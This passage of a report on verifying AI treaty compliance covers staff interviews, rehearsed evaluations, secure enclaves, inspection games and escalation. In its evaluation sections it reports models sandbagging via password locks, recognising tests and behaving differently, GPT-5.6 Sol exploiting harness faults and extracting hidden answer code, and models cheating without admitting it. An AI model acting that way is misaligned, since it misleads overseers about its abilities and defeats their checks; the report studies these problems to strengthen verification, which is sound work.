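Interviews are useful because large AI projects have needed hundreds of people. Baker and colleagues counted the names in the papers that introduced three models.

| Model | Core contributors | All named contributors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 712 | 1,254 |

The companies defined a contributor differently, and the figure for GPT-4 leaves out the Microsoft staff who helped with the infrastructure. The lists probably also leave out the people who built and maintained the data centres. But many of the people named would know nothing of a violation elsewhere in the company. The numbers indicate how many witnesses a normal project has, but a secret one might have far fewer.

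AI could reduce the number further. The three papers date from 2023 and 2024, and companies have since handed much more of the work to AI systems. NPR reported that researchers were concerned about how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up the development of its models. If automation cut the hidden run's team in the earlier example from 40 people to 4, each still with a 20% chance of revealing the run when interviewed, interviewing all 500 people on the list would expose it 59% of the time. Interviewing 50 at random would expose it only 8% of the time.

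Baker and colleagues expect that even if AI could do all the engineering, some people would remain, including managers and the staff who build and maintain data centres. Automation would therefore do less harm to the search for undeclared sites, where the witnesses are builders and suppliers. The witnesses to doctored records and second runs in known data centres are mostly engineers, so the verifier would have to rely more on re-execution and compute accounting to detect these.

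Baker and colleagues also raise the possibility of requiring that AI agents doing engineering work be trained to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A host could remove that training or never add it. Whoever did so would be one more person who knew, but in a team of four that person may already be an accomplice. The instructions people give AI agents could be more useful to an inspector than the agents' training to refuse and report. If the host had to commit to those instructions as it issued them, the verifier could later sample them like any other record of the run.

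## Testing whether evaluations were rehearsed

A host can prepare both its staff and its model for an inspection. In some ways the model is easier to prepare, because the host can copy it, retrain the copy and test it on practice questions as often as it likes.

Suppose an agreement forbids the release of any model that solves more than 30% of a set of hacking tasks. The host's model can solve 35%, but the inspectors see a score of 10%. The host could have produced the lower score in several ways, and each needs its own check. It may have shown the inspectors a different model, or the right model in a weak harness. It may have trained the model to fail the tasks it expected the inspectors to use. Or it may have run or scored the test in a way that lowered the result, for example by allowing too little time.

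The verifier should also ask which result the host wants. Companies usually want high scores because these attract customers, so most public evidence about misleading tests concerns inflated results. A host that faces a limit on dangerous abilities wants a low score, while a host that must show that its model refuses dangerous requests wants a high one.

### Matching the tested model to the one in use

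The verifier holds commitments to the checkpoints of the declared run. Before the test, she hashes the weights the host has loaded and compares the result with the committed hash of the final checkpoint. If the host trained the model further after that checkpoint, it has to declare the extra training, and she can re-execute it like any other segment.

The copies that serve customers are harder to match to the committed weights. Companies often compress a model before release by storing its weights in fewer bits, which changes the hashes. The host should declare how it did this, so that the inspector can repeat the conversion on the committed weights and compare the two files. She also needs commitments to the harness, including the model's standing instructions, its tools and any filters, because a filter that blocks hacking requests during the test would lower the score without changing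 the weights.

Hardware can certify part of this. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model inside a protected virtual machine and publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the model's standing instructions. The hardware signs a statement of what it has loaded, and an outsider can compare that statement with the policy. But each statement covers only one machine, and the host could run something else on another. The verifier should therefore choose which machines must produce statements, or replay a sample of customers' answers on the weights she tested.

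She can also buy answers as an anonymous customer and compare them with the tested model's answers to the same questions. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin did this with commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models, and found that the answers from 11 of 31 services differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had published. The services may have compressed the models to save money, so such a difference doesn't prove deception, but it is a reason to ask the host for an explanation.

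Outside evaluators today often have to work without such checks. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it used the model through an API, an interface that sends questions to the company's servers and returns the answers. An evaluator in this position has to take the company's word for which weights produced the answers.

### Llama 4 on the leaderboard

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised the score of one of them, Maverick, on LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena. Visitors to this website put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, and the site turns the votes into scores. Maverick's 1417 points put it second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to the blog post *If the Benchmark Model Is Different, the Benchmark Is Lying* (2026). But developers who downloaded Maverick got a different model from the one on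 the leaderboard, which was an "experimental chat version" that Meta had "optimized for conversationality". Meta had disclosed its use of this version in fine print, according to a news report archived in the AI Incident Database.

LMArena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer. It tightened its rules, published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results and added the released version, according to a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced. The released version ranked below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in 32nd place according to a user's post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

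A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". This is a weaker case than a secret substitution because Meta had disclosed the variant in fine print, but it shows how far a model tuned to please the judges can rise in the rankings. Users noticed the difference within days because Meta had published the released model's weights and anyone could run it. A treaty verifier testing a secret model would not have outside users to help her.

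*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study of Chatbot Arena, found that a handful of companies had privately tested several model variants before a release and could withdraw scores they did not like. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. Chatbot Arena replied that it had helped Meta with pre-release testing, as it had many other companies, and that its platform and analysis tools were open source. Willison noted that the site's users enjoy trying unreleased models, but the scale of the private testing surprised him.

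Picking the best of many attempts raises a score even if no variant is better than the rest. If 27 equally good variants are each scored with a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points above the true value. A host subject to a limit could report the lowest score instead. The host should therefore have to name the model before the test, and the verifier should count every run, including those the host broke off.

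### Questions the host has not seen

If the host knows the questions, it can train the model on them. The verifier can check for this by comparing the model's scores on familiar questions and on new ones of the same kind. Hugh Zhang and colleagues did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), writing more than 1,000 new problems to match a well-known set. Some models lost up to 8% of their accuracy on the new problems, while the leading models did about equally well on both.

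A host that wanted a low score would instead leave the model doing worse on published tasks than on new ones. In the example, the verifier might give the model 200 published hacking tasks and 200 new ones, and find that it solves 10% of the published tasks and 35% of the new ones. With sets of this size, chance alone typically produces a gap of 3 or 4 points, so a gap of 25 points needs another explanation. Small gaps are harder to interpret. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 10% and 15%, the verifier would need nearly 700 tasks in each set.

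The new tasks may also be easier. The inspector can check this by giving both sets to several models whose developers had no reason to prepare for them. If those models solve 20% of the published tasks and 22% of the new ones, difficulty explains only about 2 points of the 25-point gap. She could also reword the published tasks, which barely changes their difficulty, but a careful host may have practised on reworded versions too.

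New questions won't expose a model that the host has trained to do badly at a whole subject, because it will fail those too. Researchers have built such models, with a password that restores the full ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on a few good worked examples often brought the ability back without the password. A verifier could try the same on a copy of the host's model in a sealed room. If a handful of examples raised its score from 10% to 35%, the model probably already had the skill. She would have to train comparable models on the same examples to check, since some of the improvement could be real learning.

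### Volkswagen on the road

The best-known rehearsed test is the laboratory test of car emissions. The car stands on rollers and follows a published sequence of speeds, so manufacturers know the test in advance. According to the notice of violation that the US Environmental Protection Agency issued in September 2015, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure. It ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back in ordinary driving.

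Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the difference by putting portable instruments into three diesel cars and driving them on public roads, mostly in California. Both Volkswagens met the American limit for nitrogen oxides in the state regulator's laboratory. On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times that limit, and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, generally kept to the limit except on hilly routes, so road conditions alone could not explain the Volkswagens' excess emissions.

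The researchers published these results in 2014, but Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled about 500,000 cars that December. California's regulator tested the repaired cars and found their emissions were still too high. Volkswagen admitted to installing the software in September 2015, after the authorities refused to certify its 2016 diesel models until it explained the excess emissions. It later said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

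An AI verifier can use the same approach. She needs a test that the model can't distinguish from its normal work, and other models for comparison, as the researchers used the BMW. One method, which OpenAI researchers proposed in 2025, is to take a real conversation with a user, remove the model's last answer and have the model under test write a new one. With the customers' permission, a verifier could build a hacking test out of requests from real security engineers.

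### Models that recognise tests on their own

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that recognised the emissions test, so finding that software was strong evidence of intent. But a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it to, because benchmark questions look different from customers' hurried requests and developers train models on many tasks that resemble tests.

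In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether it came from a benchmark. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The researchers rated each model by the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript would score higher than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would get 0.5 and perfect judgment 1. The models got between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. Among the closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, each company's newest did better than its older ones.

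The figures depend on how they are measured. A fixed set of questions understated some models' ability by up to 0.08. How much real-use transcripts looked like tests also depended on which model had written the answers. This accounted for about 11% of the variation in the scores and could change the ranking. Replacing the last few messages of each conversation, as in the OpenAI researchers' method, did not remove this effect, so a test made from real conversations may still contain clues that it is a test. Li and colleagues also asked the models directly, and they treat the results as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted.

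Models sometimes mention unprompted that they might be in a test. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so in 1–2% of cases and experimental models trained by reinforcement learning did so in 20.6%. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, says that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers suppressed a model's awareness of being tested and decreased when they added it. NPR quotes OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warning that researchers are losing the ability to test models that believe nobody is watching.

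Inspectors' own equipment can reveal who is running a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) told an AI agent to explore the environment it was running in. The agent worked out which organisation was testing it from domain names and security certificates in the network settings, and it also inferred the operator's full name. An inspector who brings her own test computer into a data centre should first check what an agent could learn from it.

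A model that solves 10% of the announced tasks and 35% of the disguised ones could therefore belong to a cheating host or an honest one. The verifier can look for the cause in several places:

- Other companies' models: if several of them also do worse on the announced tasks, the cause is probably something that many training methods share.
- The training record: she can search the committed data and reward programs for the test's questions, or for rewards that depended on failing them.
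- The checkpoints: she can run both tests on a series of them. If the gap opened suddenly between two checkpoints, she can re-execute the training between them and see what it contained.
- The inside of the model: researchers have found patterns in models' internal activity that track whether a model takes a situation for a test. With access to the weights, she could suppress these patterns and run the announced test again.

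Apollo Research argues that evaluators need access to models' internals for this reason. None of these checks proves intent, but a reward program that rewarded the model for failing would come close to proving it. The verifier can decide whether the model complies with the limit without settling intent, because the agreement restricts what the model can do, and the model has solved 35% of the tasks in conditions closer to real use.

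### Running and scoring the test

Even with the right model and unseen questions, the result depends on choices made by whoever runs the test, such as how many attempts the model gets, how long it may work and which tools it has. The verifier should make these choices herself, or agree on them with the host before either side sees a result. Epoch AI has checked companies' claims this way on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, by running the models itself under controlled settings and comparing the results with the developers' published scores.

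METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. During the software tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol often exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the task had ruled out. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any public model it had tested in the same harness.

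| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. If a treaty restricted models with a time horizon above 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be permitted under one scoring rule and restricted under the other two. A host that could choose the rule after the test could choose the outcome without falsifying anything. The parties should therefore define cheating before the test, and the verifier should keep the full transcripts so that she can rescore them if the definition proves flawed.

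This sort of cheating is common. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that every model it had checked for cheating in its hacking tests tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%. Nobody had told the models to cheat, so cheating, like test awareness, does not prove that a model's host is dishonest. When UK AISI asked the models afterwards, they did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. UK AISI uses both an automated monitor and staff who read the transcripts to find cheating, and it warns that the monitor may miss cases. CAISI, its American counterpart, has also built a tool that searches transcripts for cheating.

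Whoever scores the test must also be free to report the result. METR did its evaluation under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. METR says both sides informally understood this as a check for confidential information, and that it changed none of its conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

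OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes from its contracts with outside testers. The quoted terms define the outputs of unreleased models as confidential and require written approval before publication. OpenAI says it reviews texts for confidentiality and accuracy, and that no payment depends on the results. A treaty verifier could accept the host's review of what she publishes, provided she can report the score to the other parties without the host's approval.

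### Hiding the questions from the host and the weights from the verifier

Test questions stay secret only until the host's computers process them. OpenAI and Google say they have arrangements not to store outside testers' questions, but a verifier who suspects the host cannot rely on a promise. She also cannot simply test the model elsewhere, because the host would fear losing its weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that outside testing needs to protect both sides' secrets.

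A secure enclave is one way to do this. It is a part of a processor that encrypts whatever it is working on, so that even the owner of the machine should not be able to read it. A test in an enclave goes roughly as follows:

1. Both sides read the test program and approve it.
2. The hardware signs a statement of the software it has loaded, and each side checks that this is the program it approved.
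3. The host sends the encrypted weights and the verifier sends the encrypted questions.
4. The program runs the model on the questions.
5. Only the agreed results leave the enclave, and the program deletes everything else.

In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for evaluating AI in secure enclaves, tested the method with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the test, which was deliberately small. It used the old public model GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's weights and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the secret questions. The researcher wrote the program using invented data and submitted it for approval. Writing, approving and running it took 28 minutes with everyone on a call, including 71 seconds to move the files, run the model and return the results. The researcher could still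 see the model's architecture, which a company would normally keep secret.

In 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased questions, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI used questions from MLCommons, an industry group that maintains AI benchmarks. The Singaporean questions tried to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore, according to *Double Blind Evals* (2026). The testers could not see the model's weights, and Google could see neither the questions nor the answers. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, by Google's Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), presents the method mainly as protection against models that have already seen the test.

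The pilots show that two organisations can agree on such a test and run it with secrets they care about. They didn't test whether a determined host could cheat, and the enclave was in Google's own cloud. A treaty verifier would worry about a host with physical control of the machine. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break the current protections, citing Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this type. As a backup, they suggest rerunning the tests with different questions on separate chips that both sides trust and guard.

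Secret questions also worry the host, which can't tell whether they are designed to extract its trade secrets. As in Shavit's trusted cluster, the program could output only a pass or a fail, and Baker and colleagues would also have it refuse direct access to the weights. The host could instead see more of the questions, but then it could prepare for them more easily. A pass or fail alone could hide cheating, which was found in GPT-5.6 Sol's case through its transcripts. The program would have to search the transcripts for cheating inside the enclave, or the verifier would have to read them in a sealed room and leave her notes behind.

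### Testing again without notice

A host that installs a specially prepared model for an inspection must either keep running it or switch back to its usual model once the inspectors leave. The verifier can check for a switch by repeating the test on a day she picks at random, on machines that are serving customers at the time. If the host hasn't seen the questions, she can reuse some of them to make the two scores easier to compare.

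Some change in scores between tests is normal. If a model solves 10% of 200 tasks, its score has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way, so a second score of 13% means little. Companies also update their models frequently, so the host should commit to each new version when it enters service. The verifier then knows whether she is testing the same weights. If the fingerprint is the same and the score has risen from 10% to 35%, she should look first at the harness and the test conditions.

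Testing is voluntary today, so the host can refuse a second test. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, although the two had previously worked together. A treaty would have to give the verifier the right to return, even after the model has passed a test.

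## Judging a mismatch and making staging too costly

A host that prepares long enough may get past any one of these checks, but getting past all of them is harder because each false record has to agree with every other record and with what the staff remember. The verifier can therefore judge a set of checks by how much more the host would have to falsify, how many people it would need and what that would cost.

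### What the host would have to falsify

"Nothing" in this table means that the staging leaves no false statement for that check to find.

| Check | Showcase run | Doctored records | Rehearsed evaluation | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-execution of committed records | Nothing, since the declared run is real | Checkpoints that the declared data really produces | The record of any retraining | Partly: tested on small models |
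| Compute accounting | Work to explain the second run's chip-hours | The run's length and crashes | Nothing | No: only parts tested |
| Power meters | A power pattern that fits the declared work | Readings for the altered days | Nothing | Partly: meters exist, but researchers have tested pattern recognition mostly on single chips |
| Search for other sites | Chip, power and purchase records, if the second run is elsewhere | Nothing | Nothing | Partly: satellite mapping exists, a treaty register of chips does not |
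| Interviews and whistleblowers | The second team's account of its work | The engineers' account of the run | The trainers' account of the model | Partly: whistleblower channels exist, treaty interviews do not |
| Unseen questions and repeat tests | Nothing | Nothing | Scores on new questions and on later visits | Yes, but companies take part voluntarily |

Interviews are the only check that applies to all three forms of staging, and nobody has measured how well they would work here. The costs below are rough calculations for a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP and the example cluster's declared run, assuming $2 per chip-hour and Rahman's hardware prices. They include only what the host spends to hide the violation, not the cost of the forbidden work itself.

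| Staging | Who must join in | Rough extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Showcase run, second run in a known data centre | The second run's engineers and the cluster's managers | Up to $130 million, if disguising the power pattern takes 93% more compute |
| Showcase run, second run at an undeclared site | The same engineers, plus builders, suppliers and accountants | About $1.6 billion for chips and servers, which the host can use again |
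| Doctored records | The run's engineers and whoever alters the files | Staff time if nobody re-executes the run; about $280 million for a clean substitute run if somebody does |
| Rehearsed evaluation | The engineers who retrain the model and those who run it for customers | A short retraining job, plus lost custom if the weakened model stays in service |

Re-execution makes the biggest difference to how hard it is to doctor records. A few engineers can rewrite a log, but to pass re-execution the host must pay for a clean showcase run that really leads to the checkpoints it reports. Inspectors can then use compute accounting and power meters to look for the run it is hiding. Rehearsing for an evaluation stays cheap whatever happens in the data centre, which is a reason to repeat tests often.

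Even a $1.6 billion cost would probably not stop a state that expected a decisive lead in AI. To deter such a host, the checks have to make the risk of getting caught too high.

### When cheating stops paying

In cryptography, Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2010) describes a similar suspect, a participant in a joint computation who is willing to cheat but wants to avoid getting caught. They argue that this fits many companies and governments, which cannot risk the embarrassment. Protocols that rule out cheating tend to be slow, so Aumann and Lindell designed faster ones that catch an attempt with at least a set probability, called the deterrence factor. In their general protocol, one side prepares several scrambled copies of the computation, and the other opens all but one to check them. With a similar safeguard for the inputs, three copies give a deterrence factor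 of 50%, and ten give about 90%.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* applies the idea to AI inspections. The checks deter a host when:

p × F > G

Here p is the probability that the checks catch the host, F is the penalty, and G is what the host expects to gain by cheating.

In an invented example, a host doctors the record of a declared run. Re-execution would catch the doctoring 50% of the time, power meters 40% and interviews 30%. If the three checks fail independently, the host gets past all of them with probability 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21, so together they catch it 79% of the time. To deter the host, the penalty has to be more than 1 / 0.79, or about 1.27, times the gain from cheating.

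The checks may well fail together, though. A host might assemble one secret team with the skill to fool the meters, the access to prepare the records and the loyalty to lie in interviews. If every host that could get past re-execution could also get past the two weaker checks, those checks would add nothing. The combined chance of detection would then be 50%, and the penalty would have to exceed twice the gain.

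A verifier who doesn't know how far her checks overlap should plan for the lower figure. She can reduce the overlap by choosing checks that different people would have to defeat, such as a meter inside the data centre and the sales records of a foreign chipmaker. The system overview notes that an attacker could practise on a replica of the verification equipment and then use only the methods that had worked reliably, so the detection rates that researchers measure against amateur disguises may be too high. Even after practising, the host would still have to beat every layer at once, on every attempt.

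Adding checks against one violation also does little if the host can switch to another. Baker and colleagues describe a verification regime as about as strong as its weakest subgoal, since a rational host will cheat where it is least likely to get caught. Suppose the verifier catches doctored records 79% of the time but undeclared sites only 20% of the time. The host will then choose undeclared sites, and because it has only a 20% chance of being caught, the penalty has to exceed five times the gain to deter it. The verifier should spend its next dollar on searching for those sites.

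The cost of staging reduces the gain from cheating. If cheating is worth $10 billion to the host and an undeclared site costs $1.6 billion, the net gain is $8.4 billion. At a detection rate of 50%, the penalty then has to exceed $16.8 billion, instead of $20 billion, to deter cheating.

Whether the host can keep what it gained makes a bigger difference. In the strictest of Aumann and Lindell's definitions, a participant who gets caught learns nothing from cheating. The condition then becomes:

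p × F > (1 − p) × G

At 79% detection, a penalty of 0.27 times the gain is enough, and at 50% it only has to exceed the gain. In an AI agreement, these lower penalties are enough only if inspectors catch a forbidden run before it finishes, because a host can copy a finished model's weights in minutes and nobody could be sure every copy had been destroyed. An audit in June that exposes a run from March may come too late for these penalties to be enough.

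All of these conditions assume a penalty will follow. Baker and colleagues list several, including sanctions, export controls, the loss of shared AI benefits, cyberattacks and a return to unrestricted development by the other parties. Most would also hurt whoever imposed them, so a host may doubt that anyone would. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of verification and enforcement, ends its analysis at detection and does not specify what response would deter violations.

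### A host that learns the inspector's habits

A host can watch when inspectors come and cheat when it thinks they won't. The theory of inspection games models this problem with an inspector who has a limited number of visits and a host that chooses when to break the rules. If she visits on a fixed schedule, the host cheats between visits. If the host always complies, she has no reason to pay for visits, and once she stops, the host has a reason to cheat. So in the usual solution, both sides choose at random.

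Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives the best probabilities for a game in which the host can count the visits. Suppose the inspector has one visit left and n months in which to use it, and a host that gets caught pays b times what a successful violation would have earned. She should then visit this month with probability:

1 / (n + b)

With twelve months left and a penalty equal to the gain (b = 1), the inspector visits that month with probability 1 in 13. If she still has her visit with two months left, the probability rises to 1 in 3. These figures don't depend on whether the host has already cheated in a month without a visit, so she can follow the rule without knowing whether it has.

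The inspector does better still if she announces the probabilities beforehand and makes each decision with a random device that the host can check. In von Stengel's model, the host then complies as long as any visits remain. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) also find in *Inspection games* that an inspector gains from announcing a strategy and committing to it. But she has to keep paying for visits that she expects to find nothing. If the agreement required a joint random draw, she could not choose to skip a visit.

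After the last visit, the host in this model breaks the rules in every remaining month, up to the number of violations it planned. A yearly quota of inspections would therefore be a mistake if the host could count them. As an extension, von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead set an overall frequency, again with a public random device. Suppose that a visit always exposes a violation in progress and that the host then loses its gain. With a 10% chance of a visit each month, the host would expect to benefit from a one-month violation unless the penalty exceeded nine times the gain. A three-month run would face at least one visit 27% of the time, so a penalty of 2.7 times the gain would be enough to deter it.

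### How long the verifier has to respond

Catching the host deters it only if the other parties can still respond. Gan (2026) models this in *Agreements Have a Clock* for two countries that agree to pause the most advanced AI development. The follower is six months behind the leader. If the follower secretly resumes at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's level, so the leader has that long to discover the breach and restart its own programme.

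In Gan's example, a country that complies gets a payoff of 2.5. Cheating yields 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if the rival discovers it in time, because both countries then return to racing. A 32% chance of discovery is enough to make cheating no better than complying, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. But a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. The agreement would deter a government that made this calculation, but it would offer little protection against one that valued the lead more highly than Gan assumes.

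More monitoring would reduce that risk, but the countries would not pay for enough of it. At the highest level both would accept in this example, a breach at the start of the pause would still succeed about 51% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would take about three and a half times as much monitoring.

The leader's time to respond also shrinks as the pause goes on, because the follower's computing capacity keeps growing and a secret programme that starts later catches up faster. After 24 months, the leader has 5.7 months to respond instead of 12. The monitoring needed to deter the follower then costs more than either country gains from the agreement. In the example, cooperation can last until about month 19, or month 32 if monitoring costs half as much. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months and the agreement would not work even at the start.

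Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the dates are not predictions about a real treaty. The model also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is decisive in itself. In Gan's calibration, a leader that waits out the full 36-month pause and then restarts still reaches the most advanced stage of AI first. If reaching that stage first were all that mattered, the secret run would gain the follower little. More generally, a verifier needs to find a breach faster as chips accumulate, even if the visible gap between the two countries stays the same.

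### When the alarm is false

*Inspection and crime prevention*, a 2013 paper on inspection games, defines two errors an inspector can make: raising an alarm about a party that complied and failing to raise one about a party that did not. Adding checks reduces missed violations but usually increases false alarms. If three independent checks each wrongly flag 1.7% of honest hosts, together they flag 5%.

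A false alarm rate of 5% sounds low, but most hosts may be honest. *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter on the theory of inspections, observes that inspected parties choose to comply in the vast majority of cases. Suppose that 5% of hosts cheat and the verifier carries out 1,000 inspections, with a detection rate of 79%:

| | Inspections | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating hosts | 50 | about 40 |
| Honest hosts | 950 | about 48 |

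Only 45% of the alarms are real. If deterrence works and only 1% of hosts cheat, the share drops to 14%, so a single alarm is weaker evidence of cheating when an agreement is working well.

If a second, independent test had the same error rates, 93% of the hosts that failed both would be cheating. But requiring two failures would cut the detection rate from 79% to 62%, so the penalty would have to exceed 1.6 times the gain, instead of 1.27 times, to deter cheating. The second test's false alarms must also have different causes. If an unusual type of chip caused the first alarm, repeating the same test on the same chips would repeat the mistake.

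A mismatch alone does not show whether fraud, a hardware fault or a bug in the verifier's software caused it, according to the system overview. The agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every bug as a violation, but the checks lose much of their deterrent effect if a host can dismiss every anomaly as a malfunction. The draft recommends testing the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are typical, and cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence.

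A verifier can use known error rates to rule out some excuses for a mismatch. Baker and colleagues cite two studies of random memory errors, one with rates of up to about 1 per billion device-hours and the other up to about 30. Counting each chip as one device, the invented run of 38.4 million chip-hours would have at most about one such error, even at the higher rate. A verifier who re-executed 3% of the run would have less than a 4% chance of encountering it. Cosmic rays, which can cause these errors, would therefore be an unlikely explanation for one failed segment and an implausible one for three.

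### From a question to a penalty

Baker and colleagues describe five increasingly severe responses to ambiguous findings. They leave the parties to work out much of who decides what, so the second column below shows one possible division of authority.

| Response | Who could decide | How a host could exploit it | How an accuser could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | The verifier | Answer slowly while the run continues | Ask questions that fish for trade secrets |
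| Focused investigation | The verifier, under triggers agreed beforehand | Tidy up whatever the first question pointed to | Repeat it to burden a competitor |
| More intrusive access | Host and verifier together, or a neutral panel if they disagree | Refuse on grounds of confidentiality | Read code and data it has no right to see |
| Precautionary pause | A neutral panel, within days | Move work to a site nobody has found | Stop a rival's legitimate work |
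| Partial penalty | The states in the agreement | Keep each breach small enough to pass for an error | Punish a rival on weak evidence |

Many mismatches should end with a clarification. Baker and colleagues draw on arms control studies that recommend a permanent commission of experts from both sides to deal promptly with misunderstandings and technical violations. The commission needs deadlines because time spent waiting for answers would reduce the leader's chance to respond, as a slow restart does. In Gan's example, cooperation can last until about month 15 instead of month 19 if the leader takes one month to restart its programme after a finding, and only until month 11 if it takes two.

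A focused investigation applies the ordinary checks more intensively to the suspicious site, team or period. In the earlier example, re-executing 300 segments wrongly flagged an honest host 26% of the time. If the verifier then re-executes another 300 and escalates only if that check also fails, she will wrongly escalate against 7% of honest hosts, but still escalate against 93% of hosts that falsified 1% of their segments. The second check takes another 3% of the run's compute. Baker and colleagues add that the burden of such investigations gives hosts a reason to keep careful records.

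More intrusive access means letting the verifier learn more than the agreement normally allows. For example, a compliance test might report several numbers instead of a pass or fail. Baker and colleagues note the large gap between one bit and the terabytes that large model weights may take up, though a few kilobytes could reveal an algorithm. They would first let more of the host's own employees read its declarations, and let the verifier inspect the code directly only as a last step.

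The host has to cooperate with such access, so a guilty one may refuse. Shavit would let the parties treat a refusal as a sign of guilt. Baker and colleagues would too, and they add that an agreement could define refusal itself as a violation. The host would still need a way to challenge an unreasonable demand before a neutral panel. Otherwise, a verifier could ask for the host's most valuable code and treat the refusal as proof of guilt.

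A precautionary pause stops any violation at the sites the verifier knows about, but not at undeclared sites. It would cost the example host $4.8 million a day in unused chip time, or $144 million a month. If the verifier ordered a pause after every alarm, more than half of the paused hosts in the example would be honest. A pause therefore makes sense only when a second line of evidence supports the alarm or when waiting could let the host finish a dangerous run.

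Partial penalties are meant to deter a host from committing many small breaches, each of which could pass for a mistake. If ambiguous evidence never had consequences, such a host could get the full benefit of cheating a little at a time. Baker and colleagues suggest imposing part of the penalty, or the full penalty with some probability. A pattern of alarms is a fairer trigger than a single one. If each monthly inspection has a 5% chance of flagging an honest host, that host has only a 2% chance of three or more alarms in a year. That figure assumes the alarms are unrelated, so the verifier would first have to replace any sensor that kept raising false alarms.

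### Evidence that third parties can check

Governments that impose a penalty usually did not find the mismatch themselves. In nuclear verification, the International Atomic Energy Agency judges compliance and refers apparent violations to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. Baker and colleagues advise similar caution with any device that can both detect a violation and shut down chips. They suggest requiring several parties to approve its use.

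Those parties need evidence they can examine for themselves. In Aumann and Lindell's basic model, a participant who catches a cheat cannot prove it to a judge. *Calling Out Cheaters* extends the model so that the honest side receives a certificate proving the cheating. The honest side can publish this certificate without revealing its own secrets, and nobody can forge one to frame an innocent party. The paper argues that fear of public exposure would make even a low detection rate enough to deter cheating.

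Some AI checks could produce evidence like this. For example, anyone can check whether a file matches the commitment the host signed for it. A mismatch shows that the host did not produce the file it committed to, but not whether it lost or replaced that file. A power reading, an engineer's testimony or a satellite image is easier to dispute, because outsiders have to trust whoever collected it. An intelligence agency may also refuse to explain how it obtained its evidence. A panel could accept such material as a reason to investigate but require checkable evidence before imposing a penalty.

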